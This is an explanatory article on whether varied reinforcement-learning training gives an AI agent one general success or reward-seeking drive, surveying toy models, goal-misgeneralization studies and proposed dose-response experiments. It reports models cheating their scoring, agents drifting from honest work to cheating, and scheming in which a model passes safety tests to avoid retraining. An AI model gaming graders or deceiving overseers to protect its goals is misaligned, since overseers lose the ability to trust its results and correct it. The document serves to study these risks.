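# Does varied training give an AI agent one general goal? Dose-response experiments on environment diversity

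## What the experiment is meant to find out

Researchers run dose-response experiments on environment diversity to study what reinforcement learning teaches an AI agent to pursue. They train several otherwise matched agents, each in a different number of settings, and compare how the agents behave on a task unlike any they have met. For example, one agent might have learned a single video game and another hundreds of games and puzzles. Both must now manage the stock of a small warehouse through commands neither has seen. The single-game agent will probably keep using moves that earned reward in its game. The other will probably do better, but its higher score doesn't show what it is trying to do. It may be working out what counts as success in a warehouse and pursuing that, because it pursues success in every setting. Or it may have learned so many habits that a few of them happen to fit.

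### Reward, policy and environment

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts and receives a numerical score, the reward. Training then makes small adjustments to the agent's policy so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The policy is the rule, in current systems a neural network, that turns what the agent observes into what it does next. An environment is a training setting with its own rules, observations, actions and way of scoring the agent. It can be very small. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) defines an environment for language models as a question template, a program that generates problems to fill it, and a verifier, which is a program that scores the answer. Its sorting environment generates a list of numbers for the model to put in order, then checks the answer against the output of a sorting program.

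Training uses reward to adjust the policy, but the agent doesn't need to have any notion of reward. *Physics of RL*, a theoretical post on the forum LessWrong, gives the extreme case of a policy that has memorised a table of good actions for every training environment. Such a policy would score perfectly in training but have no basis for choosing actions in other environments.

### A general drive or a stock of habits

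One hypothesis is that varied training produces a unified success drive, a single disposition, active in every setting, to work out what counts as success there and pursue it. The rival hypothesis is that training produces many context-triggered heuristics, which are learned habits that fire when a familiar cue appears and have no effect elsewhere, such as "when a door is locked, look for a key" or "when a test fails, open the test file". These habits can be clever, and an agent with enough of them may look purposeful.

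A success drive is easy to confuse with a proxy goal or with reward-seeking. A proxy goal is something that went along with reward in training and that the agent pursues instead of reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an example from the platform game CoinRun, where agents learned to run to the right because the coin was always there. Reward-seeking means acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards, even against what users or developers want. A success drive becomes reward-seeking when the agent takes "success" to mean the grader's approval, but not when it takes "success" to mean what the user asked for.

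An agent may have a mixture of general drive and specific habits, and the limited evidence points that way. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained two open-weight language models on varied coding environments where the models could cheat the scoring. They concluded that the models had learned a wide range of strategies and had "some light drive" to use them. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* similarly reports that exploits learned in training transfer to new tasks "in structured but limited ways". The experiment therefore has to find out how the balance between drive and habit shifts as training becomes more varied, since there may be no yes-or-no answer.

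### Why diversity might favour the drive

A habit that fits one game earns reward only in that game, while a general drive to find out what wins and then do it can earn reward in all of them. If an agent divides its practice evenly among N environments, training reinforces the habit in one episode out of N but can reinforce the drive in every episode. Each added environment therefore dilutes the reinforcement of the habit but not of the drive. *Physics of RL* builds this reasoning into a toy model with a critical diversity, the lowest diversity at which the general drive dominates after training. As a commenter on the post pointed out, the reasoning holds only if learning to pursue success in one environment carries over to the others. Otherwise, the agent has to learn the drive separately in each environment, just as it does the habits.

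*In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, a post discussed at length on the Alignment Forum, extends this argument. A wrapper-mind is an agent whose abilities all serve one fixed goal. The post concedes that explicitly pursuing a goal is slow and that shallow habits often do just as well. But it argues that if the environments are many and very different, any proxy goal will differ from the reward's real target in at least one of them, and training will keep correcting the agent until it aims at the target directly. The post's author later added in a comment that once there are more environments than an agent can store habits for, it must produce new habits on the spot, and training will shape whatever produces them to serve the target.

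One critic called the claim nearly circular, because whenever an agent turns up with some other goal, a defender can answer that its environments were not diverse enough. The same critic doubted that training could ever be diverse enough, since that might take a trillion episodes and a capable agent's goals could be fixed long before then. Another objection is that a clever agent that wants something merely correlated with the reward can do as well in training as one that wants the target itself, so selection cannot separate the two. Researchers can at least avoid the circularity by fixing the number of environments before they look at what the agents pursue, so that the results can prove their claim wrong.

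The objection that matters most for the experiment came later in the same discussion. An agent whose goal is to win does not know at first what counts as winning in a game it has never seen. It has to try things and see what gets rewarded, just as an agent with only habits does. What looks like a shooting game might reward standing still for thirty seconds. In that case the context-independent goal gives the agent no head start, and it is hard to see why training would have favoured it.

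The reply starts from an agent that has trained on many games and can now win unfamiliar ones. In a new game, the agent explores, works out the rules, chooses a local aim and plans towards it. A compressed table of memorised aims could explain its success in games it has already played, but not how it chooses a sensible aim in a game it has never played. The agent must therefore have some internal representation of winning in general, and the local aim must come from that.

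The critic still objected that an agent can pick a sensible aim in a new game out of habit, without any general notion of winning. If it sees players in red and blue, all carrying guns, it may try shooting at the other colour because that worked in games that looked the same. Novelty itself can also trigger a habit, such as "in a strange setting, look for a way back to a familiar one". The critic seems to be right about tasks that share nothing with training, since any agent would have to rely on trial and error there. The case for a general goal is stronger on tasks that are new in form but still let a careful agent infer what success means. On those tasks, the general-goal and habit hypotheses can predict different behaviour.

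An analogy from the same exchange shows how an agent with one general goal could come to behave differently from an agent with several narrower ones. Animals seek food, rest and mates, all of which have tended to spread their genes. An animal that wanted to spread its genes would therefore be indistinguishable from one that wanted food, rest and mates, until both learned that they could clone themselves. The first would then drop everything to do so, while the second would carry on as before.

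Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Yudelson and Ivanov consider whether diversity might work against a unified disposition. A model may form a single identity around a few tricks that always work, but if it needs many different tricks, it may learn only the tricks. They call this idea somewhat post hoc and hard to distinguish from insufficient training. It is still coherent, though, and argument alone will not settle whether more environments strengthen or weaken a drive.

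### What a series of doses adds

The simplest test compares one agent before and after training. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) trains a model with reinforcement learning in one detailed simulated environment, then tests it on outside benchmarks to see whether it learned general skills or "environment-specific heuristics". This design can show that training had an effect, but not that variety caused it, because the experiment doesn't compare different amounts of variety.

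A dose-response experiment follows the logic of toxicology studies, in which researchers give matched groups increasing amounts of a substance and examine how the response changes. Here the dose is the number of distinct environments, or of kinds of environment, that one agent trains in. An arm is a group of agents trained at the same dose. Each seed within an arm is one repeat of the training run with different random choices, and comparing seeds shows how much of a difference is due to chance. The outcome is transfer, which is the change in behaviour from the untrained starting model on tasks the agent did not train on. The most important of these tasks are structurally novel, meaning that their rules, actions or scoring differ in form, not only in appearance, from those of every training environment.

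Scores on the training environments are not a suitable outcome measure, because a model can keep improving on those environments after it stops improving on new tasks. *LegoEnv* (2026) reports this pattern in a language model trained on 1,516 environments. Its pass rate on held-out tasks rose from 37.6% to between 38.3% and 41.3% within 40 steps and then stayed in that range, a gain too small to be statistically significant, while its training reward kept rising.

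Testing several levels of environment diversity can reveal a pattern that comparing only two would miss. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) studied agents that work with images as well as text, using 256 samples from each training environment. Success on unfamiliar tasks peaked at 36.4% with 60 environments and fell to 23.6% with 160. Stopping at 60 would have suggested that variety helps, while comparing only 60 with 160 would have suggested that it hurts.

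Testing several levels of diversity also makes a null result easier to interpret. Yudelson and Ivanov reasoned that a general reward-seeking drive would have produced fairly even gains wherever the model could game a score. The gains were large on tasks resembling the training and small elsewhere, so they inferred that the model had learned a toolkit instead. But they also name insufficient task diversity as a possible cause, and an experiment at one level of diversity cannot confirm or exclude it. Several levels would show whether the gains grow more even as environments are added. Other explanations would remain, since general capability may well rise with the number of environments and would also produce a smooth curve.

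### Why the answer bears on scheming

Scheming means behaving well in order to protect a hidden aim, for instance by passing safety tests so that developers do not retrain the model. It requires an aim that persists across situations, and usually some reasoning about training. A drive that is active in every situation could be such an aim, unlike a loose set of habits. *Physics of RL* treats reward-seeking as a necessary condition for deceptive alignment, a form of scheming in which a model complies with training to keep its own goals intact. Commenters disputed this, and one exchange ended with the suggestion that a model might protect its goals only against threats after release, such as a failed safety evaluation, without thinking about reward.

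Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, explain why reward-seeking is a practical problem. By their definition, a reward-seeker aims at the grader's approval, whether it values that approval for itself or uses it to protect some other objective. A good score on a safety test therefore no longer distinguishes well-intentioned models from others, and training against bad behaviour may only teach the model more about what graders like. A drive to succeed need not become reward-seeking, since a model that pursues what a good grader would want may behave well. But if the drive grows with the number of environments, developers who add environments to make a model more skilled also raise the chance of a disposition that their tests are poorly suited to detect.

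### Which parts exist

Researchers have run the skill half of the experiment several times. Zeng and colleagues set aside 50 environments for testing, trained models on growing subsets of 256 others, and found that larger subsets gave better scores on the 50. In *Agent-World* (2026), the average score on four test domains rises from 18.4% to 38.5% as the number of training environments grows from zero to nearly 2,000, with the steepest gains between 10 and 500. *EnvFactory* (2026) finds the same flattening over a much smaller range, starting at 50 environments. These results don't distinguish the hypotheses, because a model that had learned more habits would also be prepared for more of any test. *Agent-World* attributes its early gains to better "coverage of critical interaction patterns", which reads more like accumulating habits than forming a drive.

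Research on what agents pursue, rather than how well they perform, has mostly used small games. In a grid world from *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents collect shields to protect themselves from monsters. An agent trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around during training, and it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on longer episodes had seen the monsters disappear, and after that they collected shields at about the rate of a random agent. More varied training changed what the agent pursued, but the variety was within one game. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) comes closer to a graded design. It trains agents on different mixtures of levels and scores them on both the true goal and a proxy goal, including on levels where the two call for different behaviour.

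Højmark and colleagues followed one OpenAI training run of a large language model and found that the model increasingly sided with what it believed graders reward. They measured this change over training time and did not vary the number of environments.

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have combined these parts by training matched agents at several levels of environment diversity and then measuring what they pursue on structurally novel tasks. *Physics of RL* proposes a similar experiment but does not run it. The experiment would give a language model a head start in reward-seeking reasoning, train it on subsets of the environments, and check whether it needs less of a head start when the subset is larger. *Physics of RL* argues that analyzing existing training runs instead would be hopeless, since nobody could isolate a single assumption in them.

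## What each hypothesis predicts

Both hypotheses predict that agents with more varied training will do better on unfamiliar tasks. They differ on how the improvement should grow with variety and on which tasks should show it at all. A model in *Physics of RL* gives the predicted curve for a general drive, and a short probability calculation gives the prediction for context-triggered habits.

### The drive in a single environment

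The model sorts training episodes into two kinds. In a reward-seeking episode, the agent reasons about what will earn reward and acts on that reasoning. In any other episode, it relies on what it has learned about the particular environment. Its average reward in an environment is then

p·s + (1 − p)·l

where p is the chance that an episode is reward-seeking, s is the average reward in reward-seeking episodes, and l, the local skill, is the average reward in the rest. With p = 0.01, s = 0.6 and l = 0.3, the agent earns 0.303 on average, nearly all of it from local habits. The difference s − l is the skill gap. When it is positive, thinking about the reward helps.

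Reward-seeking is narrower than a general success drive, but the formula does not depend on graders. According to the post, the same analysis would fit any pattern of thought that leads to reward in a large enough share of training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* likewise treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training would favour about equally. So p can also stand for the chance that a general success drive governs an episode.

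Because p, s and l must stay between 0 and 1, the model gives each one a hidden variable that can take any value. These are z for p, x for s and y for l. A sigmoid, the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^−z), converts the hidden variable into a number between 0 and 1. Training then moves the hidden variables in whatever direction raises the average reward. The rates below are a reconstruction from the post's description. They assume plain gradient ascent, in which each hidden variable moves in proportion to how much a small change in it would raise the reward:

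- drive (z): p(1 − p)(s − l)
- skill when the drive is active (x): p·s(1 − s)
- local skill (y): (1 − p)·l(1 − l)

The factor p at the front of the first two rates slows the drive's growth. Training can improve the drive only in episodes where it appears, and those are rare at the start, so local skill gets nearly all the practice.

With the numbers above and equal learning rates, the drive's hidden variable initially changes at a rate of 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.3, or about 0.003. The hidden variable for local skill changes at 0.99 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 0.21, which is 70 times faster. Under these equations, in a single environment, local skill rises from 0.3 to 0.6 while p rises only from 1.00% to about 1.01%, and the skill gap closes. As local skill keeps improving, the gap turns negative and training begins to push the drive down.

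According to the post, a drive can still come to dominate in a single environment in two ways. It can start with a skill advantage over local habits that improve slowly, or it can start with no advantage but improve fast enough with practice to overtake them.

The drive loses in the worked example only because local skill can catch up. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analysed a model in which it cannot. Their agent is a weighted mixture of policies, and training changes only the weights. They proved that gradient ascent sends the weight of every policy that earns less than the best one towards zero. If s and l were fixed in this way and s were larger, the drive would take over from any starting p, however small, and one environment would be enough. Diversity is therefore needed because habits improve while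 the drive is still rare.

In a language model, the outcome of that race depends on which methods the model has already learned. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve arithmetic puzzles, then used reinforcement learning to train it on harder ones. Before the reinforcement learning, some copies learned to work forwards from the given numbers, some to work backwards from the result, and some to do both. On the harder puzzles, the copies with one method levelled off at about 60% (forwards) and 50% (backwards), while the copies with both reached at least 95%. Most of the gain came from choosing the right method for each puzzle and a smaller part from carrying it out better, and no new method appeared.

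In the toy model's terms, p changed more than s or l. But both methods were common before reinforcement learning began, so we can infer little from this result about a drive that starts at 1%. The result also casts doubt on giving each drive a single p, because the model learned to work forwards on one type of puzzle and backwards on the other. Training can evidently make a way of thinking more common in some settings and less common in others. A drive trained this way would itself be triggered by context.

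### What more environments change

More environments help the drive through spillover, meaning that a gain in one environment also produces a smaller gain in the others. If N identical environments share a spillover of c, each receives its own gain plus a fraction c of the gain from every other one, which multiplies the learning rate by 1 + c(N − 1).

Suppose that the drive spills over at 0.5 and that local skill does not spill over at all. In the worked example the drive needs a 70-fold boost to match the starting rate of local skill, so 1 + 0.5(N − 1) must equal 70, which gives N = 139. A rarer drive needs proportionally more:

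| Starting chance of the drive (p) | Head start of local skill | Environments that cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 times | 13 |
| 0.01 | 70 times | 139 |
| 0.001 | 700 times | about 1,400 |

Each tenfold drop in p requires about ten times as many environments, so the points lie close to a straight line on log-log axes.

These numbers compare speeds at the first step of training, whereas the critical diversity concerns the end. The two can differ considerably because the rates change during training. Following the reconstructed equations from p = 0.01 to the end of training gives a critical diversity of roughly 70 to 100 environments if the skill that goes with the drive also spills over at 0.5. In that case s rises along with l, and the gap stays open. If the drive spills over but its skill doesn't, local skill closes the gap sooner and the critical diversity is above 200.

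The conclusion depends on the drive spilling over more than the habits do. If local skill also spilled over at 0.5, all three rates would increase by the same factor. Agents trained in 139 identical environments would then learn faster than agents trained in one, but diversity would not change the outcome.

*Physics of RL* also reports simulations with varied environments. Each environment is a point in an abstract space, and spillover weakens with distance. Learning rates, starting skills and the starting chance of reward-seeking vary at random. The simulations used three arrangements of points: a bell-shaped cloud in four dimensions, a four-dimensional cloud with more outliers, and a bell-shaped cloud in 100 dimensions. Each simulation raised the number of environments from 1 to 10,000 in 16 steps and recorded when reward-seeking took over. In all three arrangements, the rarer reward-seeking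 was at the start, the more environments it took for reward-seeking to take over. This relationship was nearly a straight line on logarithmic axes, with similar slopes across the three arrangements.

The author's condition for this result is that reward-seeking brings a skill advantage on average and spills over to other environments at least as well as direct skills do. This is looser than the condition for identical environments, where equal spillover gives no effect. The difference is probably because, among many unequal environments, a few will start with fairly common reward-seeking and can make it more common in the others.

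The simulations show that the result doesn't depend on the environments being identical, but they can't be used to work out how many environments an experiment needs. The author rescaled the distances in each arrangement so that the critical diversity matched a chosen target, and says the absolute values mean little and only the slopes matter. An AI coding model wrote the simulation code, which is another reason to check the result independently.

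### What smooth equations leave out

The equations treat training as a smooth process that slightly but steadily reinforces even a drive with p = 0.001. Real training samples a limited number of episodes, and if none of them contains a successful use of the drive, training does not reinforce it.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured what this does to a rare but useful habit. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text puzzles. In a typical puzzle, a key usually opens a chest but sometimes jams, and occasionally the lock has changed and only a hammer will work. After a few failures, the better choice is to switch tools. They controlled how often the training puzzles showed that switch, then applied reinforcement learning to groups of attempts at the same puzzle. The model could learn to switch from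 a group only if it had switched and won in at least one of those attempts.

In most runs, the model learned the habit of switching on all nine test rules or on none of them. Of 210 runs, 138 ended with the habit on none, 53 on all nine and 19 on some. The chance of learning it rose with the expected number of groups containing a successful switch, which the researchers calculated before training. The chance was one in ten at about 10 such groups, even at 35 and nine in ten at 80. Below that range, training removed between a quarter and a half of the model's small initial probability of switching, because it kept rewarding the key.

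This experiment supports the main assumption of the drive model. In one run, the AI never tried the hammer on one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching tools on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. The general habit of trying the other tool when the usual one fails had spread to that rule. But all nine rules belonged to one kind of puzzle, so the result doesn't show that a drive would spread as easily between tasks as different as a spreadsheet and a maze.

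The experiment also suggests that the amount of training could explain an apparent effect of diversity. Showing the model the same 400 puzzles eight times instead of once raised the number of successful runs from 1 in 10 to 10 in 10. The model did not need new puzzles as long as it had enough chances to succeed with the habit. If agents at higher doses of diversity also get more training, the extra episodes alone could produce a drive.

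This changes the predicted curve for the environment experiment. Near the critical diversity, agents trained at the same dose with different seeds should split into two groups, one with a strong drive and one with hardly any. The average strength of the drive would then rise smoothly with the dose, even though no agent had a drive of intermediate strength.

Simulations by the research group Geodesic point the same way. In one, an agent could use either of two strategies that earned the same reward or a third that earned less. With smooth updates, the agent settled on whichever of the two better strategies was more likely at the start. With small samples, runs that started with the two exactly tied split, some settling on one strategy and some on the other. In another simulation, honest work succeeded 80% of the time and cheating always succeeded. When cheating started out rare, the agent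 settled on honest work first and moved to cheating only much later. A general drive that starts out rare could emerge just as late, so agents in an arm whose training stopped early might seem to have only habits. The simulations cover a single task, and Geodesic lists training on several tasks as an open extension.

### Objections to the drive model

*Physics of RL* calls several of its assumptions strong and unrealistic. Its model puts each episode in one of two classes, although an episode can contain a bit of both. It treats reward-seeking as a single quantity and adds up spillovers linearly. It also assumes that practising local habits has no effect on reward-seeking skill. The paper suggests that dropping this assumption would make reward-seeking easier to reach, since an agent that knows an environment well can use that knowledge when it reasons about reward. The model also trains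 on all environments at once, but the paper reports much the same behaviour when they come in order of increasing difficulty.

A commenter objected that the model ignores how much of a network's capacity each skill uses. One general skill that works everywhere takes less capacity than hundreds of local ones, so if the model accounted for capacity, a drive that generalizes very well should take over however rare it was at first. But if reward-seeking merely relies on local skill that the agent needs anyway, it uses extra capacity without adding reward, and training should not produce it. Accounting for capacity could therefore move the predicted curve in either direction.

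The author sets aside length penalties, which are a simpler kind of disadvantage. Many developers penalise long reasoning, and thinking about what will earn reward takes extra words. If a penalty took 0.1 off the reward in drive-led episodes, the skill gap in the worked example would shrink from 0.3 to 0.2, and cancelling the head start would take about 209 environments instead of 139. A penalty of 0.3 would remove the initial advantage, so spillover would have nothing to amplify.

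Another objection is that the model doesn't distinguish a general goal from a general skill. If reward-seeking is defined as the part of an agent's thinking that generalizes across environments, the definition also covers arithmetic, which generalizes too, as the same commenter pointed out, but isn't a goal. Every equation still holds if we replace "reward-seeking episode" with "episode in which the agent does the sums carefully". The model therefore predicts the same curve for the drive as for any general skill that starts rare and spills over well. Fitting that curve to data would show that something general had spread, but wouldn't show that the agent had a general aim.

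Another commenter questioned whether the drive's skill would improve faster. Explicit thinking about reward might help an agent find better strategies and apply them elsewhere. Drives tied to a particular context might instead make the best strategies easier to notice and learn. The model takes the learning rates as inputs, so it can't show which possibility is right.

### The argument from optimization power

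A different, older argument leads to a similar prediction. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* when training would produce a model that searches for good actions instead of one with ready-made responses. They measured search effort in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining candidates.

Training has a total of P bits to spend. It can spend them on tuning responses directly, or it can build a search procedure that supplies x bits of its own whenever the agent faces a task. Building that procedure costs f(x) bits. If there are N kinds of situation and each needs a completely different policy, training has to divide its remaining effort among them, whereas the agent can apply its whole search to whichever situation it is in. The total effort that goes into each situation is

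(P − f(x))/N + x

and the argument assumes that training settles on the x that makes this total largest.

As an invented example, suppose training has 1,000 bits to allocate, and building a search that contributes 10 bits in every situation uses 500 of them. With 10 situations, direct tuning gives each one 100 bits, while the search plus tuning with the remaining 500 bits gives each one 60, so direct tuning is better. With 100 situations, direct tuning gives each one 10 bits, and the search plus tuning gives 15. The two approaches are equal at 50 situations, and the search is better above that.

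The formula allows either a sudden or a gradual change, depending on f, which nobody knows for a real network. If every bit of search is equally hard to build, training should switch at a single value of N from no search to as much as it can build. If each extra bit is harder to build than the last, the amount of search should grow gradually as N rises.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model and acknowledge that N depends on how finely one divides the world into situations, and that the formula assumes the optimization needed to build a search procedure doesn't depend on N. They also describe a case where diversity isn't needed. If a maze is long enough, a general maze-solving method takes less space to store than a list of every turn, so a training process that favours compact solutions might produce a general solver from one maze. So an agent trained at the lowest dose of diversity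 could already have a general method.

The two models share their main assumptions. In Hubinger and colleagues' formula, one search procedure serves every situation, so general ability carries over perfectly, but each situation also needs its own tuning, so local skill doesn't carry over at all. If habits carry over between environments better than the theorists assume, both predictions weaken together, so their agreement isn't independent support.

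The hypotheses also predict different things, since more varied training could produce a stronger planner without producing an agent that pursues success in general. A search procedure needs an objective, and that objective may be a proxy goal. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, it might head for the red objects, and its ability to search would only make it better at finding them. As a safety measure, they suggest training many narrow systems on restricted tasks to make learned search less likely.

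### What a stock of habits predicts

For the habit hypothesis, a simple coverage model serves as a baseline. It is an illustration devised for this comparison, not a published result. Suppose that each training environment has a chance q of teaching a habit that happens to help with a particular test task, and that these chances are independent. The chance that one environment doesn't help is 1 − q, and the chance that none of N environments helps is (1 − q)^N. The agent therefore has at least one useful habit with chance

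1 − (1 − q)^N

The table shows this for several values of q. One row covers a task that needs three habits at once, each with its own 2% chance.

| Test task | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 | N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One habit needed, q = 0.02 | 2% | 8% | 28% | 73% | 99% |
| Three habits needed, q = 0.02 each | 0% | 0% | 2% | 38% | 98% |
| One habit needed, q = 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.8% | 3% | 12% | 40% |
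| No habit can help, q = 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the top row, the agent only collects habits, and each new environment adds less than the one before. A plot with an ordinary axis shows these shrinking gains. On a logarithmic axis, the natural choice when the number of environments runs from 1 to 256, the same numbers form an S-shaped curve. It stays low, climbs steeply and levels off, much as one might expect if a drive had taken over somewhere in the middle.

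Switching to an ordinary axis doesn't solve the problem, though, because the curve for a task that needs three habits together still speeds up before it slows down. Success goes from 2% at 16 environments to 38% at 64. A researcher could easily mistake that rise for a threshold, but the agent has only become more likely to have all three habits. Reducing q to 0.002 keeps the shape of the single-habit curve and moves it to the right, so the agent reaches even odds at about 350 environments instead of 34.

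Gains that come quickly and then flatten, as in *Agent-World*, are what coverage predicts for tasks fairly close to the training environments.

### Where the predictions part

The two hypotheses predict clearly different results only in the last row. If a test task contains none of the cues that trigger the agent's habits, the habit curve stays at zero when more environments of the same kinds are added. A general drive should make the curve rise on the same task once the dose passes the critical diversity, provided the task gives a careful agent some way to infer what success means. Transfer to distant tasks therefore distinguishes the hypotheses better than the steepness of a curve.

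It is hard to be sure that q is zero. If researchers train 100 agents in one environment each and all of them fail the test task, the usual statistical rule implies that q is probably below 3%. But if q were 3%, an agent trained in 256 environments would have a useful habit more than 99.9% of the time. Failure at low doses is therefore weak evidence that habits cannot help at high ones. Researchers have to build the test task so that the cues are missing, and check this against the list of training environments.

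A flat curve on distant tasks would also be hard to interpret, because an agent with a drive that works only in settings resembling its training would look the same there as an agent with nothing but habits. In both cases, varied training would have failed to produce one general goal, although the first agent might be much more capable in familiar settings. Barzdukas and colleagues built a language model that could answer questions from six groups. After they trained it with reinforcement learning on three of the groups, it refused to answer questions from the other three. This shows that an agent can do well wherever training rewards it and still fail to use the same abilities elsewhere. It doesn't show how often this would happen naturally, because they had planted the pattern beforehand through fine-tuning.

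## Choosing the dose: more environments or more kinds of environment

"More diverse training" can mean more levels of one game, more games, more ways of presenting the same game, or games that are more detailed and require longer plans. The argument that diverse training produces a general drive is about environments with different rules and scoring, and it may not apply to other kinds of variety. An experimenter who varies the wrong thing could find a flat dose-response curve even if the drive is real. In the best-known example of this risk, agents trained on a huge variety of levels still learned the wrong goal.

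### Varied levels, one wrong goal

The CoinRun agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* trained on 100,000 levels with different arrangements of obstacles and enemies, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to a random spot, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end.

More levels of this sort could not have helped. "Get the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward in all of them, so the reward did not favour either goal. The varied layouts made the agents more skilled but did not determine which goal they learned. The researchers list variety as a precondition for the failure, because agents with too little of it tend to memorise sequences of moves that fail in a new level.

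The researchers then trained a series of agents with the coin at a random spot in some share of the levels. Randomizing it in 2% of the levels, or 2,000 out of 100,000, was enough to make the agents pursue the coin far more reliably, and larger shares helped further. Measured by number of levels, the dose was the same as for the first agents, because only the coin's placement, the feature that separates the goal from its proxy, had changed.

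A maze experiment in the same paper shows that the size of the change matters too. An agent trained with cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner during training and enlarged the region from size 1 to size 16. The agents gradually got better at finding cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, since the cheese was no longer always in the corner. The agents probably kept relying on location because heading for the corner still brought them close to the cheese.

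A few CoinRun levels put the coin far from where the proxy led, while many maze levels moved the cheese a short way. The few large changes seem to have taught the agents more than the many small ones, though the two games differ too much for a reliable comparison.

### How large a share must tell the goals apart

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* defines this feature. A level is non-distinguishing if every behavior that does best on the proxy goal also does best on the true goal. It is distinguishing if some behavior that does best on the proxy goal falls short on the true goal by more than a set amount. A CoinRun level with the coin at the right end is non-distinguishing, and one with the coin on a side ledge is distinguishing.

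The paper also proves that a proxy goal can survive training when distinguishing levels are rare. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and distinguishing levels make up a share α of training. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average reward is within α of the best possible. Training never finds the exact best policy, only one within some margin ε of it, so if α is no larger than ε, training can stop at the proxy-pursuing agent. With α at 1%, pursuing the proxy lowers average reward by at most 0.01. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but whether it happens depends on which goal is easier to learn.

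To see when it happens, the researchers built three small grid worlds. In one, a mouse looks for cheese that usually lies in a corner. In another, the cheese usually lies on a dish. In the third, the agent earns reward for opening chests, and keys are usually so scarce that collecting every key is worthwhile. The share of training levels that distinguished the intended goal from the proxy ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and the test used only such levels. Under ordinary training, the agents pursued the proxy until the share reached about 10% in the corner and key worlds and about 1% in the dish world. Below those shares, they still did well at the proxy goal on the test levels, so they had kept their skill but were using it toward the wrong goal.

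*In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* claims that varied training corrects any proxy, because the proxy must fail in at least one environment. This result suggests that one environment may be too few. If a proxy fails in one of 256 environments and the agent practises all of them equally, the failures make up 0.4% of training. Ordinary training did not correct the agents at that share in any of the three grid worlds. Adding environments weakens a proxy only if the proxy fails in a large enough fraction of them. But these thresholds come from small networks trained from scratch, and a language model whose earlier training already shapes how it interprets a task's purpose might need fewer corrections or more.

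The same paper also tested training that favours levels with high regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese lies away from the corner, so those levels come up more often than they would by chance. In the corner world, every regret-based method tested produced agents that went for the cheese at a share of 1%, where ordinary training had failed. The most elaborate method, which edited copies of high-regret levels and calculated the best possible score with a solver, worked in all three worlds at every share above zero.

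Without the solver, the method has to estimate the best possible score from the highest score the agent has reached. In the key world, agents rarely reached a high score on distinguishing levels by luck, so the estimates were too low and the method did worse than ordinary training.

In a dose-response experiment, the way environments are selected during training changes the dose. Two arms can have the same list of environments, yet agents in one may spend far more of their practice on the few that expose a proxy. Researchers should either draw environments at fixed rates in every arm or record what each agent practised on.

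An agent's behaviour inside an environment also matters. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a cross-shaped board in four versions. The goal is always the centre, but each version has its own background colour and starts the agent at a different tip of the cross. An agent that goes straight to the goal makes one particular move for each colour, so it can learn to choose moves by colour. If it visits the other tips first, it sees every colour with every move, so colour no longer predicts the move, even though there are still only four versions.

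Their method begins each training episode with a period of pure exploration, and agents trained this way did better on unseen versions of several standard test environments. A skilled agent that goes straight for the reward sees less of each environment, so the number of environments can overstate the variety it has encountered. Researchers could measure this effect by logging the states that agents visit.

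### Axes of variety for language-model agents

With language-model agents, researchers can vary more than the layout of a level. The table shows the main axes of variation for the warehouse agent from the introduction.

| What varies | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Clear a backlog one day, cut storage costs the next | Commands, rules and reports |
| Worlds | A warehouse, a hospital rota, a trading game | Little besides the model |
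| Harness | The same warehouse with renamed commands or a shorter record of past steps | Task, rules and scoring |
| State richness | Stock reports with more text to read | Task, commands and scoring |
| Planning complexity | Orders that take forty steps instead of five | The general kind of work |

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the first two rows. It defines an environment as a set of rules that a computer can run, and a task as a goal within those rules, along with its constraints, starting conditions and a check for success. Only a new environment changes the rules. On this definition, CoinRun's 100,000 levels are starting conditions in a single environment.

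The position paper also proposes a test of whether two environments differ. The same set of probing agents acts in both, and researchers compare the records of observations, actions and feedback. If every probing agent produces the same pattern of records in both, the two are the same environment as far as an agent can tell. Rewriting the warehouse program in another programming language would therefore add nothing to the dose. The paper measures no effects, but researchers could use its test to remove duplicates before counting environments.

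The choice between tasks and worlds matters because diversity favours a general drive only if the drive transfers between environments more than habits do. Habits transfer very well between tasks that share one set of commands and rules. For example, a trick for moving pallets also works on backlogs and storage costs. Adding more of these tasks should make an agent better in the warehouse without giving a general drive much of an advantage, so worlds with different rules are a better dose for this experiment.

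The environments should also differ in what counts as success, because an agent gets no practice at working that out if the answer is always the same. The behavioural test doesn't check for this. A warehouse with renamed commands would pass it as a new environment, even though success there means the same thing as before.

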